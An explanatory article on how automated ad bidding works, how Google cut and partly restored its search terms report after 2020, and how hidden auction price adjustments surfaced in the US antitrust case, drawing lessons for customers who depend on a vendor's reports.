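# How much advertisers can see of the automated systems that spend their money, and what it teaches about overseeing AI

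## How automated ad buying works and what the advertiser sees

Companies pay search engines, websites and apps to show their ads online. Auctions set most of the prices, and a new auction runs each time someone searches or opens a page. Advertisers once chose their own bids, but most now give a budget and a goal to Google, Meta or another vendor, whose software buys the ads for them. The vendor also decides what advertisers can see of this automated system. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024) puts worldwide digital advertising revenue at more than $600 billion, with nearly 60% of it from ads on the platforms' own sites.

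Businesses that buy access to AI models are in a similar position, though advertisers have been in it for longer. Both pay for the work of a system that another company runs, and both see only as much of that work as the company shows them.

### From keyword to recorded sale

Google's *About the search terms report* uses the example of a florist and a man named David, who wants a Valentine's Day bouquet and types "red roses" into the search box. Those words are the search term, which the trade also calls a "query". The florist has set a budget and chosen "roses" as a keyword. Google matches keywords to search terms, so the florist's ad may appear on David's results page.

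The match type determines how closely a search term must relate to the keyword. Exact match requires the same meaning or intent, and phrase match requires the search to include the keyword's meaning. Under broad match, the default, the search only has to be related to the keyword. Google's *About keyword matching options* gives "mediterranean diet books" as a search that the broad match keyword "low carb diet plan" might match. The florist can limit these matches with negative keywords, which are words or phrases it doesn't want its ad to show for.

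Google's *The ad auction* describes the next step, the auction. The system gathers every ad whose keywords match the search closely enough. It drops ads that are ineligible, such as those targeting another country, and ads below a minimum quality, then orders the rest by a number called Ad Rank. Ad Rank depends on the bid and other factors, including the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the context of the search, and the competition.

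Google lists the factors in Ad Rank but not their weights, so this example simplifies Ad Rank to the bid times a quality score. The florist bids $1.00 a click with a quality score of 8, for an Ad Rank of 8. A rival bids $1.20 with a quality score of 5, for an Ad Rank of 6. The florist wins with the lower bid and also pays less than it bid. According to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser pays only what it takes to clear the thresholds and beat the ad ranked just below. A bid of 75 cents would have tied the rival (0.75 × 8 = 6), so the click costs the florist about 75 cents. Economists call this a second-price auction because the runner-up's bid sets the price. Google adds elsewhere that an advertiser with a higher-ranked ad may pay more in return for greater certainty of winning, one of several price adjustments that later came up in court.

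When David clicks the ad, Google stores a cookie, a small file in his browser that identifies the click. If he buys a bouquet, a tag (code that the florist installed on its site) reads the cookie and reports the sale to Google. Google then counts the sale as a conversion, meaning an action the advertiser wants that someone takes after seeing or clicking an ad.

Suppose 100 clicks at 75 cents each lead to five orders of $60 each. The florist's cost per acquisition (CPA), which is ad cost divided by conversions, is $15. Its return on ad spend (ROAS), which is the sales credited to ads divided by ad cost, is 4. Both numbers depend on attribution, the rule for crediting conversions to ads. If David buys roses from the same florist every February, his order counts like any other, so neither number isolates incremental sales, those that would not have happened without the ads. To estimate incremental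 sales, the florist needs a holdout experiment, which withholds the ads from randomly chosen people or regions and compares sales with and without them.

### Handing over the bids

So far the florist has picked its own bid. Google's *About Manual CPC bidding* describes this option, in which the advertiser sets the most it will pay for a click. Under automated bidding, the florist chooses a goal, such as getting as many orders as possible at an average ad cost of $20 each, and the vendor's system sets every bid.

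The arithmetic starts from a prediction. If the system estimates a 5% chance that David's click will end in an order, then at $20 an order the click is worth $1.00. For a searcher with a 1% chance it is worth 20 cents. The system then scales all of the florist's bids by a common multiplier:

bid = multiplier × predicted chance of a conversion × target CPA

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, derives bids of this form and explains how a system finds the multiplier. The system estimates it from past data, then adjusts it as the money is spent. In the simplest version, where the budget is the only constraint, the system compares the price of each auction with the average it can afford, which is the budget divided by the number of auctions. It bids a little lower after an auction that costs more than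 this average and a little higher after one that costs less. Live systems typically adjust such settings every half hour or so, according to *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for bidding algorithms written partly by staff of the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

Advertisers have good reasons to accept all this. The signals listed in Google's *About Smart Bidding* include the searcher's city, browser and local time, the exact words of the search, and whether the person has visited the advertiser's site before. A manual bidder can adjust for device and location, but nobody can weigh every combination of signals by hand while a results page loads. Li and Tang (2022) argue in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that only the platform has the data and computing power to bid optimally.

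It is harder to tell how much automated bidding improves results. Aggarwal and colleagues, who all work at Google, say it improves performance by adjusting to predictions in real time and saves advertisers work. If an advertiser measures the improvement by sales credited to its ads, part of it may be sales that would have happened without them.

Advertisers widely use automated bidding. Bergemann and colleagues cite Google's claim that over 80% of its advertisers used it in 2023. They also cite the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which found that advertisers using it supplied 40–50% of Google's UK search advertising revenue in 2019. On Facebook, 90–100% of UK advertisers used the default automated setting, which did not let them specify a maximum bid. Because people tend to keep default settings, the Facebook figure is weaker evidence of what advertisers prefer. Advertisers give up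 still more control with Google's Performance Max, which buys ads on all the company's channels, such as Search, YouTube and Gmail, from one budget and for one goal.

### What there is to see

A florist that no longer sets its own bids has to learn from reports how its money was spent. It may want to know four separate things, and a vendor can disclose one while withholding another.

The florist may want to know which searches the system bid on and in which placements (the particular websites, apps or videos) the ad appeared. Google's search terms report lists the searches that triggered the florist's ads, except those with too little activity, which Google omits on privacy grounds. The bidding system does not have this gap, because it uses the text of the actual query as one of its signals.

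The florist can see what it paid for its clicks, but it cannot check that 75 cents was the minimum because it cannot see the rival's Ad Rank or the threshold used to set that price.

To understand the reported results, an advertiser needs to know the counting rules as well as the totals. For video ads under Smart Bidding, Google treats ten seconds of viewing as an engagement and credits the ad with a website conversion if one follows within three days, even if the viewer never clicked the ad. A florist unaware of that rule could easily assume that the reported "conversions" were people who clicked and then bought.

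Finally, an advertiser may want to know when the system changed. Google announces some changes. In November 2021, as Li and Tang recount, it moved part of AdSense, its program for placing ads on other companies' websites, from second-price to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its full bid. In June 2026 Google began relabeling its bidding strategies and assured advertisers that the underlying behavior "remains exactly the same". An advertiser can do little to check that assurance, and is even less likely to notice an unannounced change. As Google tells advertisers, it is normal for an ad's position to fluctuate. Li and Tang show that when automated bidders meet in second-price auctions, one advertiser's adjustment can set off a cascade of responses that shifts the whole market. A drop in the florist's orders might come from a new pricing rule, a rival's bigger budget, or a seasonal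 fall in demand.

All of this concerns visibility, which is what a customer can learn about the system's actions, prices and results. It is separate from control, which is what the customer can change. Google gives the example of an eyeglasses seller who finds "wine glasses" in the search terms report and adds "wine" as a negative keyword. If the report omitted "wine glasses", the seller could still block the word but would have no reason to. Without negative keywords, the seller could see money being spent on people shopping for wine glasses but could not prevent it. A US federal court also distinguished between the two in an August 2024 opinion, which found that Google had used monopoly power to overcharge for search text ads. The Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides from the case, quotes the court's finding that Google's text ads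 had degraded in two ways: advertisers received less information in search query reports (the court's name for the search terms report), and they could no longer opt out of keyword matching.

### One company on every side

The vendor spends the advertiser's money, sells the ad space, runs the auction and reports the results. Previously, separate firms could act for the website and the advertiser, with an exchange holding the auction between them. Several works describe how this changed, including *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which says that Meta and Google took over both roles and hold the auctions themselves. Li and Tang describe the platform's bidders as competing with one another on values the platform predicts, under rules it designs.

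Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal–agent problem. One party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for it, and the agent knows more about the job and has its own interests. A driver who can't tell a worn brake from a sound one has this problem with the garage. Paying by results helps if the principal can measure the results, but in advertising the agent usually measures them too.

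Researchers model this double role explicitly. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (2024) pairs automated bidders that maximize each advertiser's value with platforms whose auctions maximize the platform's revenue. Yang and colleagues combine both aims in a single problem. Their bidding algorithm maximizes value for the advertiser within its budget and target cost, while meeting thresholds for the platform, such as keeping total revenue at or above what a baseline algorithm earned. They also add a floor price to stop the advertisers' bidders from colluding on low bids, which would hurt the platform's revenue but presumably benefit the advertisers. This is a research benchmark, and it does not show that Google or Meta constrain their own bidding in the same way.

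Bergemann and colleagues quote the UK regulator's 2020 warning that platforms with market power might use automated bidding "to extract more rent from advertisers". They also quote its principle that platforms should act in customers' best interests when they choose on customers' behalf. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020), the regulator also proposed that Google and Facebook give advertisers the means to independently verify the ads they buy on the two companies' own sites.

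Still, the vendor and the advertiser often want the same thing. With a target CPA of $20, the system can spend an average of at most $20 per conversion, so 100 orders allow it to spend $2,000. If it gets better at finding buyers and delivers 120 orders, it can spend $2,400. As long as the target is the limit on spending, the vendor earns more by delivering more. Aggarwal and colleagues state the general result that the vendor's revenue cannot exceed the most that advertisers would pay for what they get, given their budgets and targets, and that it equals that amount when every advertiser spends up to their budget or target. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) derives a similar equality for target-CPA advertisers by assuming, among other things, that a conversion is worth exactly the target to the advertiser.

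Much depends on that assumption. Suppose each order earns the florist $24 before ad costs, and the system could find 80 orders at an average of $16. The florist would spend $1,280 and keep $640. But the florist's stated goal was as many orders as possible at an average of $20, so the system goes on to 100 orders and spends $2,000, and the florist keeps $400. The extra 20 orders cost $36 apiece, so the vendor takes in $720 more while the florist keeps $240 less. This can happen without any malfunction because, as Li and Tang point out, a bidder with a target on the average can bid above value in some auctions and let cheaper wins elsewhere pull the average down.

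The vendor's interests also diverge from the florist's when the budget limits spending. If a $2,000 budget will run out either way, the vendor collects the same amount whether it delivers 100 orders or 130, although a happy florist may raise the budget next month. Under a target CPA, how much the vendor can spend depends on how many conversions it counts. If 30 of the 100 credited orders would have come in without the ads, the florist has paid about $29 for each incremental order, while its report shows $20.

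### Why vendors hold data back

Vendors give several reasons for withholding data from advertisers. One is privacy, since a rare search term may reveal who typed it. Google cites its privacy standards when it leaves low-volume terms out of the search terms report. Vendors also fear gaming. If advertisers knew exactly how the system ranks ads, some would write for the formula instead of the reader, and fraudsters would learn what to avoid. Vendors also want to protect trade secrets, because detailed reports could help a rival reconstruct their prediction models and auction rules.

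The remaining reason is that customers who see more tend to interfere more, which vendors say makes results worse. An advertiser who blocks a website after one bad week, or splits a campaign into small pieces, may leave the system with less data to learn from. Google advises advertisers to judge Smart Bidding only over longer periods, such as a month or more, that include at least 30 conversions.

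## Google's search terms report after 2020

Google cited privacy, the first of these reasons, when it cut back its search terms report in September 2020. The change is unusually well documented because advertisers could compare the new reports with years of fuller ones, and the government's antitrust case later made some of Google's internal documents public.

### What the report used to list

From 2007 until the cut, the report listed every search that had led to at least one click on the advertiser's ad, according to the court's August 2024 opinion. Each search had its own row, with figures such as the average price per click and the total spent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), which gives one side's view of the trial evidence, argues that advertisers had no other way to get this information.

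Large companies routinely used the report. A JPMorgan Chase witness testified that the bank used it to compare keywords and decide which to spend more or less on. A witness from The Home Depot said it helped the retailer spot searches it didn't want to bid on, which it could then block with negative keywords.

Much of the blocking concerned rare searches. Ginny Marvin, then editor-in-chief of a trade site, gives a small example in Search Engine Land's *Google’s search terms move will make millions in ad spend invisible*. On the morning she wrote the article, she blocked an irrelevant word that had cost a campaign more than $3 for a single click. She blocked the word rather than the whole search because the word could appear in many other searches.

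### The cut and what it hid

Google told advertisers that the report would now include only terms that "a significant number of users" had searched for, and would leave out other terms even if they had received a click. It did not say how many users counted as significant, and The Home Depot's witness still didn't know the number at trial. The court's opinion later disclosed that the threshold was 50 "cookied" impressions a day.

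An impression is one display of a result or ad, and "cookied" presumably means that the browser carried a Google cookie. Google assigns these cookies even to people who haven't signed in and links their search history to the cookie, so it can tell one browser from another. The count covers all Google searches, including those that never showed the advertiser's ad. Even so, 50 a day is a high threshold, and a phrase that people search for 27 times a day, or about 10,000 times a year, would miss it.

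Agencies measured the loss within days by calculating the share of search spending that went to listed terms. Turbett, Edrington and Konowal (2020) did this for all clients of their agency, Seer Interactive, in *Google Ads Removes Search Terms for 28% of Paid Search Budgets*. They compared August 31 with September 1, then watched for another week in case Google's data was late. The listed share stayed at its new level. MediaPost's *Numbers Behind Google Fallout From September Search Term Update* reports the agency Tinuiti's comparison of August with September for its own clients. Another agency, Clean Digital, described more than 60 accounts in an article for the ad-fraud company Lunio. JPMorgan's witness gave a large advertiser's account of the loss.

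| Sample | What it measures | Listed before | Listed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer clients, from Turbett and colleagues | Spend | 98.7% | 71.0% |
| Seer clients | Clicks | 98.3% | 77.9% |
| Tinuiti clients, US desktop text ads, from MediaPost | Spend | 98% | 74% |
| Tinuiti clients, US phone text ads | Spend | 96% | 75% |
| Clean Digital accounts, from Lunio | Spend | 98.4% | 70.1% |
| Clean Digital accounts | Clicks | 98.8% | 79.1% |
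| JPMorgan Chase, from the U.S. Department of Justice | Keyword performance | about 95% | about 80% |

The figures differ partly because each source counted something different. Seer's "28%" is the fall in the listed share of spend, and the total hidden share was 29%. Tinuiti separated text ads from Shopping ads, which show products with pictures and prices. The listed share was lower for Shopping ads, and on desktop it was already only 77% in August, for no clear reason. JPMorgan's figure refers to "keyword performance", which may mean clicks or something else. A famous bank also gets many searches for its own name, which easily meet the threshold for being listed. An advertiser with rarer searches, such as one selling spare parts for old tractors, probably lost a far larger share of its data.

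The hidden share also depends on whether it is measured by spend or by clicks, because hidden clicks cost more. In Seer's data after the cut, hidden searches accounted for 29% of spend but 22% of clicks, so a hidden click cost about 44% more than a listed one. The same calculation for Clean Digital's accounts gives about 61%. One possible reason is that rare searches are often more specific and may be worth more to the advertiser. Turbett and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that automated bidding pays high prices while it learns how unfamiliar searches perform. These totals are consistent with both explanations.

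Neither JPMorgan nor The Home Depot moved its spending elsewhere in response. JPMorgan's witness said the bank already bought about as much advertising as Microsoft's Bing could supply, roughly 10% of its paid search budget.

### Was it about privacy?

Naresh (2021) made Google's public case in *Improving the search terms report while maintaining user privacy*, arguing that people expect more privacy than they used to and that a report listing only common searches keeps the searchers anonymous. Four years later, Marvin, who had left journalism to become Google's liaison with advertisers, gave the same account. In a reply reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Defends Hidden Search Terms As Solely Privacy Driven* (2025), she wrote that she had asked about the change when she joined the company and learned that the reason was "solely privacy-driven".

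Some rare searches identify people, because people type their own names, addresses and diagnoses into search boxes. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of the users' names, and New York Times reporters still traced one set to a woman in Georgia. Google's report reveals less, since it doesn't group searches by person. But advertisers can compare it with their own records, and Google lets them break it down by time and by conversion. If a small florist sees one order from the search "flowers after miscarriage", on a day with one online order, it knows who typed those words. That is one answer to a practitioner, quoted by the software company Karooya, who asked what an advertiser could possibly reverse-engineer from a search term.

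That argument justifies some limit, but it doesn't explain why Google waited until 2020. In 2011 Google, citing privacy, stopped telling website owners which searches had brought signed-in users to their unpaid listings, but it kept giving advertisers search data for another nine years. Writing as a journalist in 2020, Marvin noted that privacy laws had recently taken effect in Europe and California, but Google would not tell her whether they had prompted the change.

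The privacy argument doesn't explain the breadth of the cut either. The threshold is based on how often people type a phrase, regardless of what it contains, so "same day peony delivery Leeds" disappears along with somebody's name and address. Marvin's article proposed that Google remove only personal and sensitive searches. Such a filter would miss some of them, because software can't always tell that an unfamiliar word is a name. A threshold based on frequency avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognizing what a search contains.

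The government also presented evidence that Google had considered offering a private mode for its search engine in 2019 and decided against it. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of search, testified that one reason was concern about losing billions of dollars in revenue. In 2020, Google adopted a different privacy measure, which reduced the information its advertisers received.

Google's staff had warned in an internal presentation, as a matter of customer relations, that the data loss "will be substantial" if Google dropped the one-click rule. This shows that Google knew what advertisers stood to lose, but not that privacy was a pretext.

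Collin Slattery, who founded the agency Taikun Digital, analyzed $20 million of spending across 933 campaigns in 2025 and concluded that Google hides searches in order to sell low-quality traffic. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads hidden search terms cost advertisers*, clicks from hidden searches in this sample cost 52% more than clicks from listed ones, and Slattery put the waste at 85 cents of every dollar. But the poor results came mainly from brand searches, which include the advertiser's own name. Among all other searches, hidden and listed ones performed about equally well, which is evidence against a policy of hiding bad traffic. Brand searches may differ because people who type only a florist's name probably want flowers, while those who add "refund phone number" don't, and their search is rarer and so more likely to be hidden.

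Privacy was probably a real reason for the change. The evidence also suggests that Google could impose a much blunter rule than privacy required because the customers it hurt had no alternative. The court found that Google's text ads had degraded, but it later declined to make Google restore the report.

### Why looser matching made the loss worse

The cut would have mattered less if keywords had still worked as they did in 2007. Exact match once required a search to match the keyword word for word, so a florist with the exact match keyword "red roses" hardly needed a report to know which searches it was paying for.

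Google relaxed the rule in steps, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which cites Google's blog posts and testimony. In 2012 Google extended exact and phrase match to close variants of a keyword, such as misspellings, plurals and abbreviations. Advertisers could opt out, and those who did eventually accounted for 30% of revenue, according to the government's expert witness, the marketing professor Kinshuk Jerath. In September 2014 Google removed the opt-out. In 2018 it let exact match keywords trigger ads on searches that used different words with the same meaning, and in 2019 it did the same for phrase match.

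Looser matching reaches buyers whose wording the florist never thought of, and it spares a small business from listing every plural. But Google warned in 2019 that users of exact match might see higher costs, because their ads would enter more searches.

Google advised advertisers who disliked the new matches to block them with negative keywords. A keyword now covers its synonyms, but a negative keyword doesn't, so a florist that blocks "dried roses" must block "preserved roses" separately. At the time of the trial, the florist also had to add plurals and misspellings, though according to Google's current help page, negative keywords now cover misspellings automatically. One trial exhibit contains a complaint about "the tedium of continuously adding more and more negatives", and some advertisers manage more than a billion keywords. Jerath pointed out that large advertisers may have software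 for this work, but small ones won't.

The 2020 cut removed the list that advertisers had been using to choose their negative keywords. Looser matching brings in more searches that nobody anticipated, and many of these are rare, which makes them the most likely to fall below the threshold. Jerath told the court that an advertiser can't come up with negative keywords for searches it doesn't know it is matching.

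### Working around the gap

Agencies already analyzed rare searches by splitting each one into words and short phrases, known as n-grams, and totaling the cost and conversions for each n-gram across searches. Turbett and colleagues show a list of searches in which a reader would easily miss the word "ppc" (pay-per-click), although the account had spent $2,727 on searches containing it.

Adding searches together helps because a single click is almost no evidence of a search's value. If 5% of clicks lead to an order, then about 95 of every 100 searches with one click each will bring no order, even if the searches are good. This also weakens a claim by Seer, which sells this kind of analysis. Seer said that 15% of budgets at more than 30 businesses went to searches that didn't convert, most of them rare. Some of that money was wasted, but some only looks wasted because each search had so few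 clicks.

Suppose the florist's report lists 150 clicks on searches containing the word "dry", such as "how to dry roses", and none led to an order. At its usual order rate of 5%, the florist would expect seven or eight orders. The chance of getting none by bad luck is 0.95 to the power of 150, or about 1 in 2,200, so the florist can safely block the word. Now suppose the threshold hides 120 of those clicks. With the remaining 30, bad luck would produce no orders about one time in five. The florist would still see searches containing "dry", but would not have enough evidence to block the word.

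Some advertisers block words without waiting for evidence. The florist might guess that people who type "jobs" or "free" don't want to buy flowers. Blocking those words works even on searches that never appear in any report. But it also blocks "roses with free delivery", and the florist will never find out how many customers the shop lost as a result.

Advertisers can recover a few of the searches missing from the report by recording what visitors type into the search box on the advertiser's site. Turbett and colleagues recommend this because they found that up to 25% of visitors repeat their Google search there.

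The remaining way to measure the rare searches Google hides is to subtract the listed terms from the account's totals, which Google still reports. The agency Koozai describes how to read the difference from the rows at the foot of the report. For example, if an account spends $100,000 and gets 2,000 conversions, and the listed terms account for $72,000 and 1,600 conversions, those terms cost $45 per conversion. The hidden terms account for the other $28,000 and 400 conversions, or $70 per conversion.

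The advertiser now knows that the hidden searches are more expensive on average, but not which ones to block, or whether to block any. Suppose a conversion is worth $100 to it before ad costs. Then the hidden searches bring in $40,000 for $28,000 and are worth keeping as a group. If every hidden search costs about $70 per conversion, a complete list would change nothing. But the totals would be the same if $14,000 of the spending bought 350 conversions, at $40 each, and the other $14,000 bought 50, at $280 each. An advertiser that could see the more expensive searches would block them, giving up $5,000 of value to save $14,000. The advertiser can't tell by subtraction which case it is in, so it doesn't know whether the missing list is worth $9,000 or nothing.

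Advertisers can find out which keywords have the most hidden spending by subtracting the listed spending on each keyword from what Google charged for it. An analysis published by Search Engine Land did this and found that the hidden share varied widely between keywords. An advertiser can pause the keywords with the most hidden spending or move them to a stricter match type, but either step also loses some good searches because it affects the whole keyword.

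Subtraction also carries over any flaw in the conversion count. Browser Media's *Google Ads ‘Other’ search term data, and what to do about it* describes a campaign in which unlisted searches accounted for 80% of the spending and 90% of the conversions. By those numbers, the unlisted searches looked better than the listed ones. The client then followed up the conversions, which were sales leads, and found that they were low quality. Nobody could trace the bad leads to the searches that produced them.

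### The partial restoration and what remains hidden

In September 2021 Google reversed part of the cut. Naresh wrote that advertisers had asked for more data and that Google had found a way to show more searches within its privacy standards. Google did not say how many search terms it would add, and the added terms went back only to February 1, 2021.

In the same announcement, Google said that searches from before September 2020 that fell below the new threshold would remain available only until February 1, 2022. An advertiser that hadn't saved its own copy by then lost years of data on rare searches, which were its best source of negative keywords. It also lost the baseline for checking how much the new threshold had hidden.

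Google offers a partial substitute in a separate report, search terms insights, which groups all searches into themes, including those too rare to list. The paper *44.0% of the Median Account’s Search Clicks Land in Google’s Leftover Category* (Ivitskiy, 2026) examined 6.6 million clicks in this report across accounts that one agency managed. In the median account, 44% of the clicks were in a single row labeled "other search terms", which names no theme. The report also has no cost column, so an advertiser can't work out what that row cost.

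The most recent large measurement is Slattery's, from July 2025. MediaPost's *Google Scrapes Profit From Heavy Use Of Hidden Search Terms* reports that hidden terms accounted for 26.7% of spending on search campaigns and 33.5% on shopping campaigns. Individual accounts ranged from 12.6% to 73.3%. (A range of "27% to 73%" circulating on LinkedIn seems to mix Slattery's average with the highest single account.) Practitioners in the Karooya discussion reported 20–23% for online shops and 30–50% for other accounts. Adthena's *How hidden search terms are impacting your Google Ads* puts the average at 51%, but Adthena sells search data to advertisers and benefits from a high number.

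Advertisers therefore probably can't see the searches behind a quarter to a third of their spending, though the share varies widely between accounts. The agencies found about the same share in the first week of September 2020. The samples differ too much to show that the restoration had no effect, but it can't have come close to undoing the cut.

### Reports for AI Max

In May 2025 Google announced AI Max, an option for search campaigns that matches ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords. It can also write the ad text and choose the page the ad leads to. Google planned to start moving campaigns to AI Max automatically in September 2026 from Dynamic Search Ads, an older format based on the content of the advertiser's website.

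In May 2026 advertisers noticed a new passage in one of Google's help pages about the searches that the report does list. Google states there that the listed term is "the best approximation of the user's intent" for searches by photograph (Google Lens), searches in its AI-written answers (AI Overviews) and conversational search (AI Mode), and searches completed by autocomplete. Until then, advertisers had generally assumed that the listed words were the ones people typed.

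Google has to enter some text in each row of the report, even when the search doesn't supply a suitable phrase. A person who photographs a wilting rose bush types no words, and a long exchange in AI Mode may contain no single phrase that sums it up. Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Alters Search Terms Reporting For AI Queries In Google Ads* adds that a short summary may be easier to review than fragments of conversation, and that Google may not want to pass raw conversations to advertisers.

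Negative keywords are again hard to use. Suppose the report lists the photograph as "rose bush care" and the florist blocks those words. The next photograph of a sick plant may appear as "why are my roses dying", and the florist pays again. PPC Land's *Google’s search terms report now shows AI intent not what users typed* quotes a practitioner who compared the work to "playing whack-a-mole with shadows". The article argues that businesses selling to other businesses have the most to lose. They get few conversions, so automated bidding learns slowly, and a single word may separate a buyer from a student. Google has not explained how far a listed term can differ from the original search, or how negative keywords apply to a search it has interpreted.

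Advertisers also want to know whether AI Max finds new customers or takes over searches their keywords already covered. Brad Geddes, co-founder of the ad software company Adalysis, found cases in which AI Max got credit for conversions that existing exact and phrase match keywords could have won. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Max Inferred Intent vs Raw Text* gives Marvin's explanation on Google's behalf. Marvin said that in the examples Google checked, AI Max had matched an autocomplete suggestion in a Maps search, so Google's keyword priority rules had not failed. Advertisers could not have worked this out from the search terms report.

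Google has since begun to show more, starting with a view that pairs AI Max search terms with landing pages. *Google Ads New AI Max Reporting For Search Ads Journey* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google promised a single report that would follow a search ad from start to finish, with details to come later in the year. In October an advertiser found what may be an early version. *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns* (Rijo, 2026) describes it using the account of a car wash with 353 clicks over 30 days. Each row shows a search with the headline, description and landing page that the person saw. Four new columns give the source of the match and of each part of the ad.

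In the rows that Rijo could see, AI Max had found most of the matches, while the advertiser had supplied all the headlines, descriptions and landing pages. The columns should help answer Geddes's question, because an advertiser can look for searches that AI Max matched even though a keyword already covered them. None of the four columns shows whether a search term is what someone typed or an approximation. In one row, from a window-tinting campaign, the search term is blank.

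## Price and bidding changes in Google's ad auction

Advertisers noticed the 2020 cut within days because their report got shorter, but price increases were much harder to spot. For years Google changed its search ad auction in ways that raised prices, and it rarely told advertisers. The details came out in the antitrust case in which the court found that Google had overcharged for text ads.

### How Google ranks ads and sets the price

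The August 2024 opinion gave the basic formula behind Ad Rank:

score = bid × predicted click rate − penalty

The predicted click rate is Google's estimate of the chance that this searcher will click this ad. Multiplying it by the bid gives the most Google could expect to earn by showing the ad once. The penalty lowers the score of ads that put users off, presumably because people who regret one click will click less in future.

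As in the florist's auction, the winner pays just enough to match the next ad's score. Suppose A and B are competing and neither has a penalty. A bids $4 and has a click rate of 0.20, for a score of 0.80. B bids $3 and has a click rate of 0.10, for a score of 0.30. A would match B at $1.50 a click (1.50 × 0.20 = 0.30), so A pays $1.50. If A's ad carried a penalty of 0.05, A would need a score of 0.35 before the penalty to match B, and the same click would cost $1.75.

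A can't check this price, and apart from the two bids, everything in the calculation is Google's own estimate.

### Squashing, format pricing and randomized ranking

The opinion described three adjustments that Google made to this auction. One of them, squashing, narrows the gap between the click rates by raising the runner-up's. If Google treats B's click rate as 0.15 instead of 0.10, B's score rises to 0.45 and A has to pay $2.25 to match it. A keeps the same position but pays 50% more. If Google closed the gap completely, A would pay B's full bid of $3 and get no discount for having the ad that people prefer.

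There is a reasonable case for some squashing, because click rates are only predictions and an established ad with a long record of clicks could shut out a newer one that is just as good. But squashing can't help B in this example. A bids more, so A wins even if Google treats the two click rates as equal, and squashing changes only A's price.

Format pricing applies to the extras that can appear with an ad, such as additional links or a phone number. Suppose extra links raise A's click rate from 0.20 to 0.25. Under the plain formula, A would now need to pay only $1.20 a click to match B's 0.30. A would get a quarter more clicks and more of the page, but Google would still earn 30 cents each time it showed the ad. So Google has a fair reason to charge for formats, but it also sets the charge, and A can't tell how much of its price is for the extra links.

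With randomized ranking, Google sometimes swaps two ads whose scores are close, so the ad with the highest score doesn't always win. Suppose, for illustration, that a swap is possible whenever the lower score is at least 80% of the higher one. A's score is 0.80, and a new rival, C, bids $3.50 with a click rate of 0.20, for a score of 0.70. A will lose some auctions that it used to win. To rule out a swap with C, it needs a score above 0.875, which means bidding about $4.40 instead of $4. Each bid helps set the price for the ad ranked above it, so prices rise when many advertisers bid more to avoid swaps.

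Google has said publicly that the extra cost buys greater certainty of winning. This is accurate but incomplete, because Google created much of the uncertainty by swapping the ads.

These reasons may justify having the adjustments, but they don't explain why Google set them at levels that raised prices so much, or why it kept quiet about the increases.

### Why advertisers did not notice

Auction prices vary from week to week, and Google kept each increase small enough to pass for this "noise". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September to decide the remedies, repeats the earlier finding that Google "took care to avoid blowback from advertisers".

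Suppose the florist's average price per click varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10%, and Google raises prices by 5%. If the florist compares its average price before and after the increase, it needs about 32 weeks of data on each side to distinguish the difference from chance (twice the standard error), even if nothing else changes. That is more than a year of records. Google could make several more changes in the meantime, and eight increases of 5% compound to 48%.

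Google can avoid this problem by testing a new setting on a fraction of its traffic and comparing the results with the rest of its traffic that week, so seasons and competitors affect both groups equally.

An advertiser that noticed an increase would probably have blamed something other than Google. According to the August 2024 opinion, advertisers attributed price changes to themselves, their competitors or the season in 85% of the explanations they gave. These guesses were sensible, because in the squashing example A's price would also have gone from $1.50 to $2.25 if B had raised its bid from $3 to $4.50, and A could not have told from its account which had happened.

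The opinion also records a worry inside Google that advertisers who knew about its experiments would game them. These experiments test whether advertisers keep spending when prices go up. A large advertiser that knew it was in the test could cut its budget for two weeks, make the increase look unprofitable, and restore its budget once Google dropped the increase. This is a good reason not to disclose an experiment while it is running, but a much weaker one after the experiment is over and Google has adopted the new price for everyone.

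### What the court refused and what it ordered

The federal government and the states asked for four measures on behalf of advertisers, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on each in September 2025. Google had broken the law through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and the harm to advertisers followed from the monopoly those deals protected. Judge Amit Mehta therefore required each measure to fit what Google had done wrong, and he required evidence that it would help competition or stop the abuse from recurring, not just that it would benefit advertisers.

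Of the three requests that failed, Mehta was most sympathetic to the one for search-term data. He had already found that Google could trim the search terms report only because it had no serious competition, and he called the wish to fix this "understandable". But the plaintiffs asked for the old report "and then some". They wanted 18 months of data on every individual ad Google had shown, including ads nobody clicked, with the search, keyword, price, position and conversions. Google already supplied all but one of the requested measures, but only as totals for clicked ads. Its vice president for search ads, Muralidharan, testified that the request would cause an "explosion of the amount of information".

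The plaintiffs also had little evidence that the data would help competition. Their economic expert gave no opinion on the question. They relied on Paul Vallez of Skai, which makes tools for managing search ads. He said that finer data would allow better recommendations and that "some of those could lead to budget shifting". Mehta found this evidence too weak to change his earlier finding that advertisers divide their spending among search engines roughly by market share. He accepted that advertisers would benefit from more data but concluded that the benefit to competition did not justify requiring Google to provide it.

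Mehta also objected to a clause that entitled advertisers to "any other metric" they needed to judge their ads. Vallez agreed that an advertiser could use it to ask about searchers' ages, locations or email information, and Mehta didn't want to settle disputes over such requests.

A narrower request to restore the pre-September 2020 report would have met the objections about scope. It would probably still have failed on competition grounds, because advertisers have nowhere else to go and a better report wouldn't move much of their spending. By this reasoning, giving customers their information back becomes harder to justify as a monopoly gets stronger.

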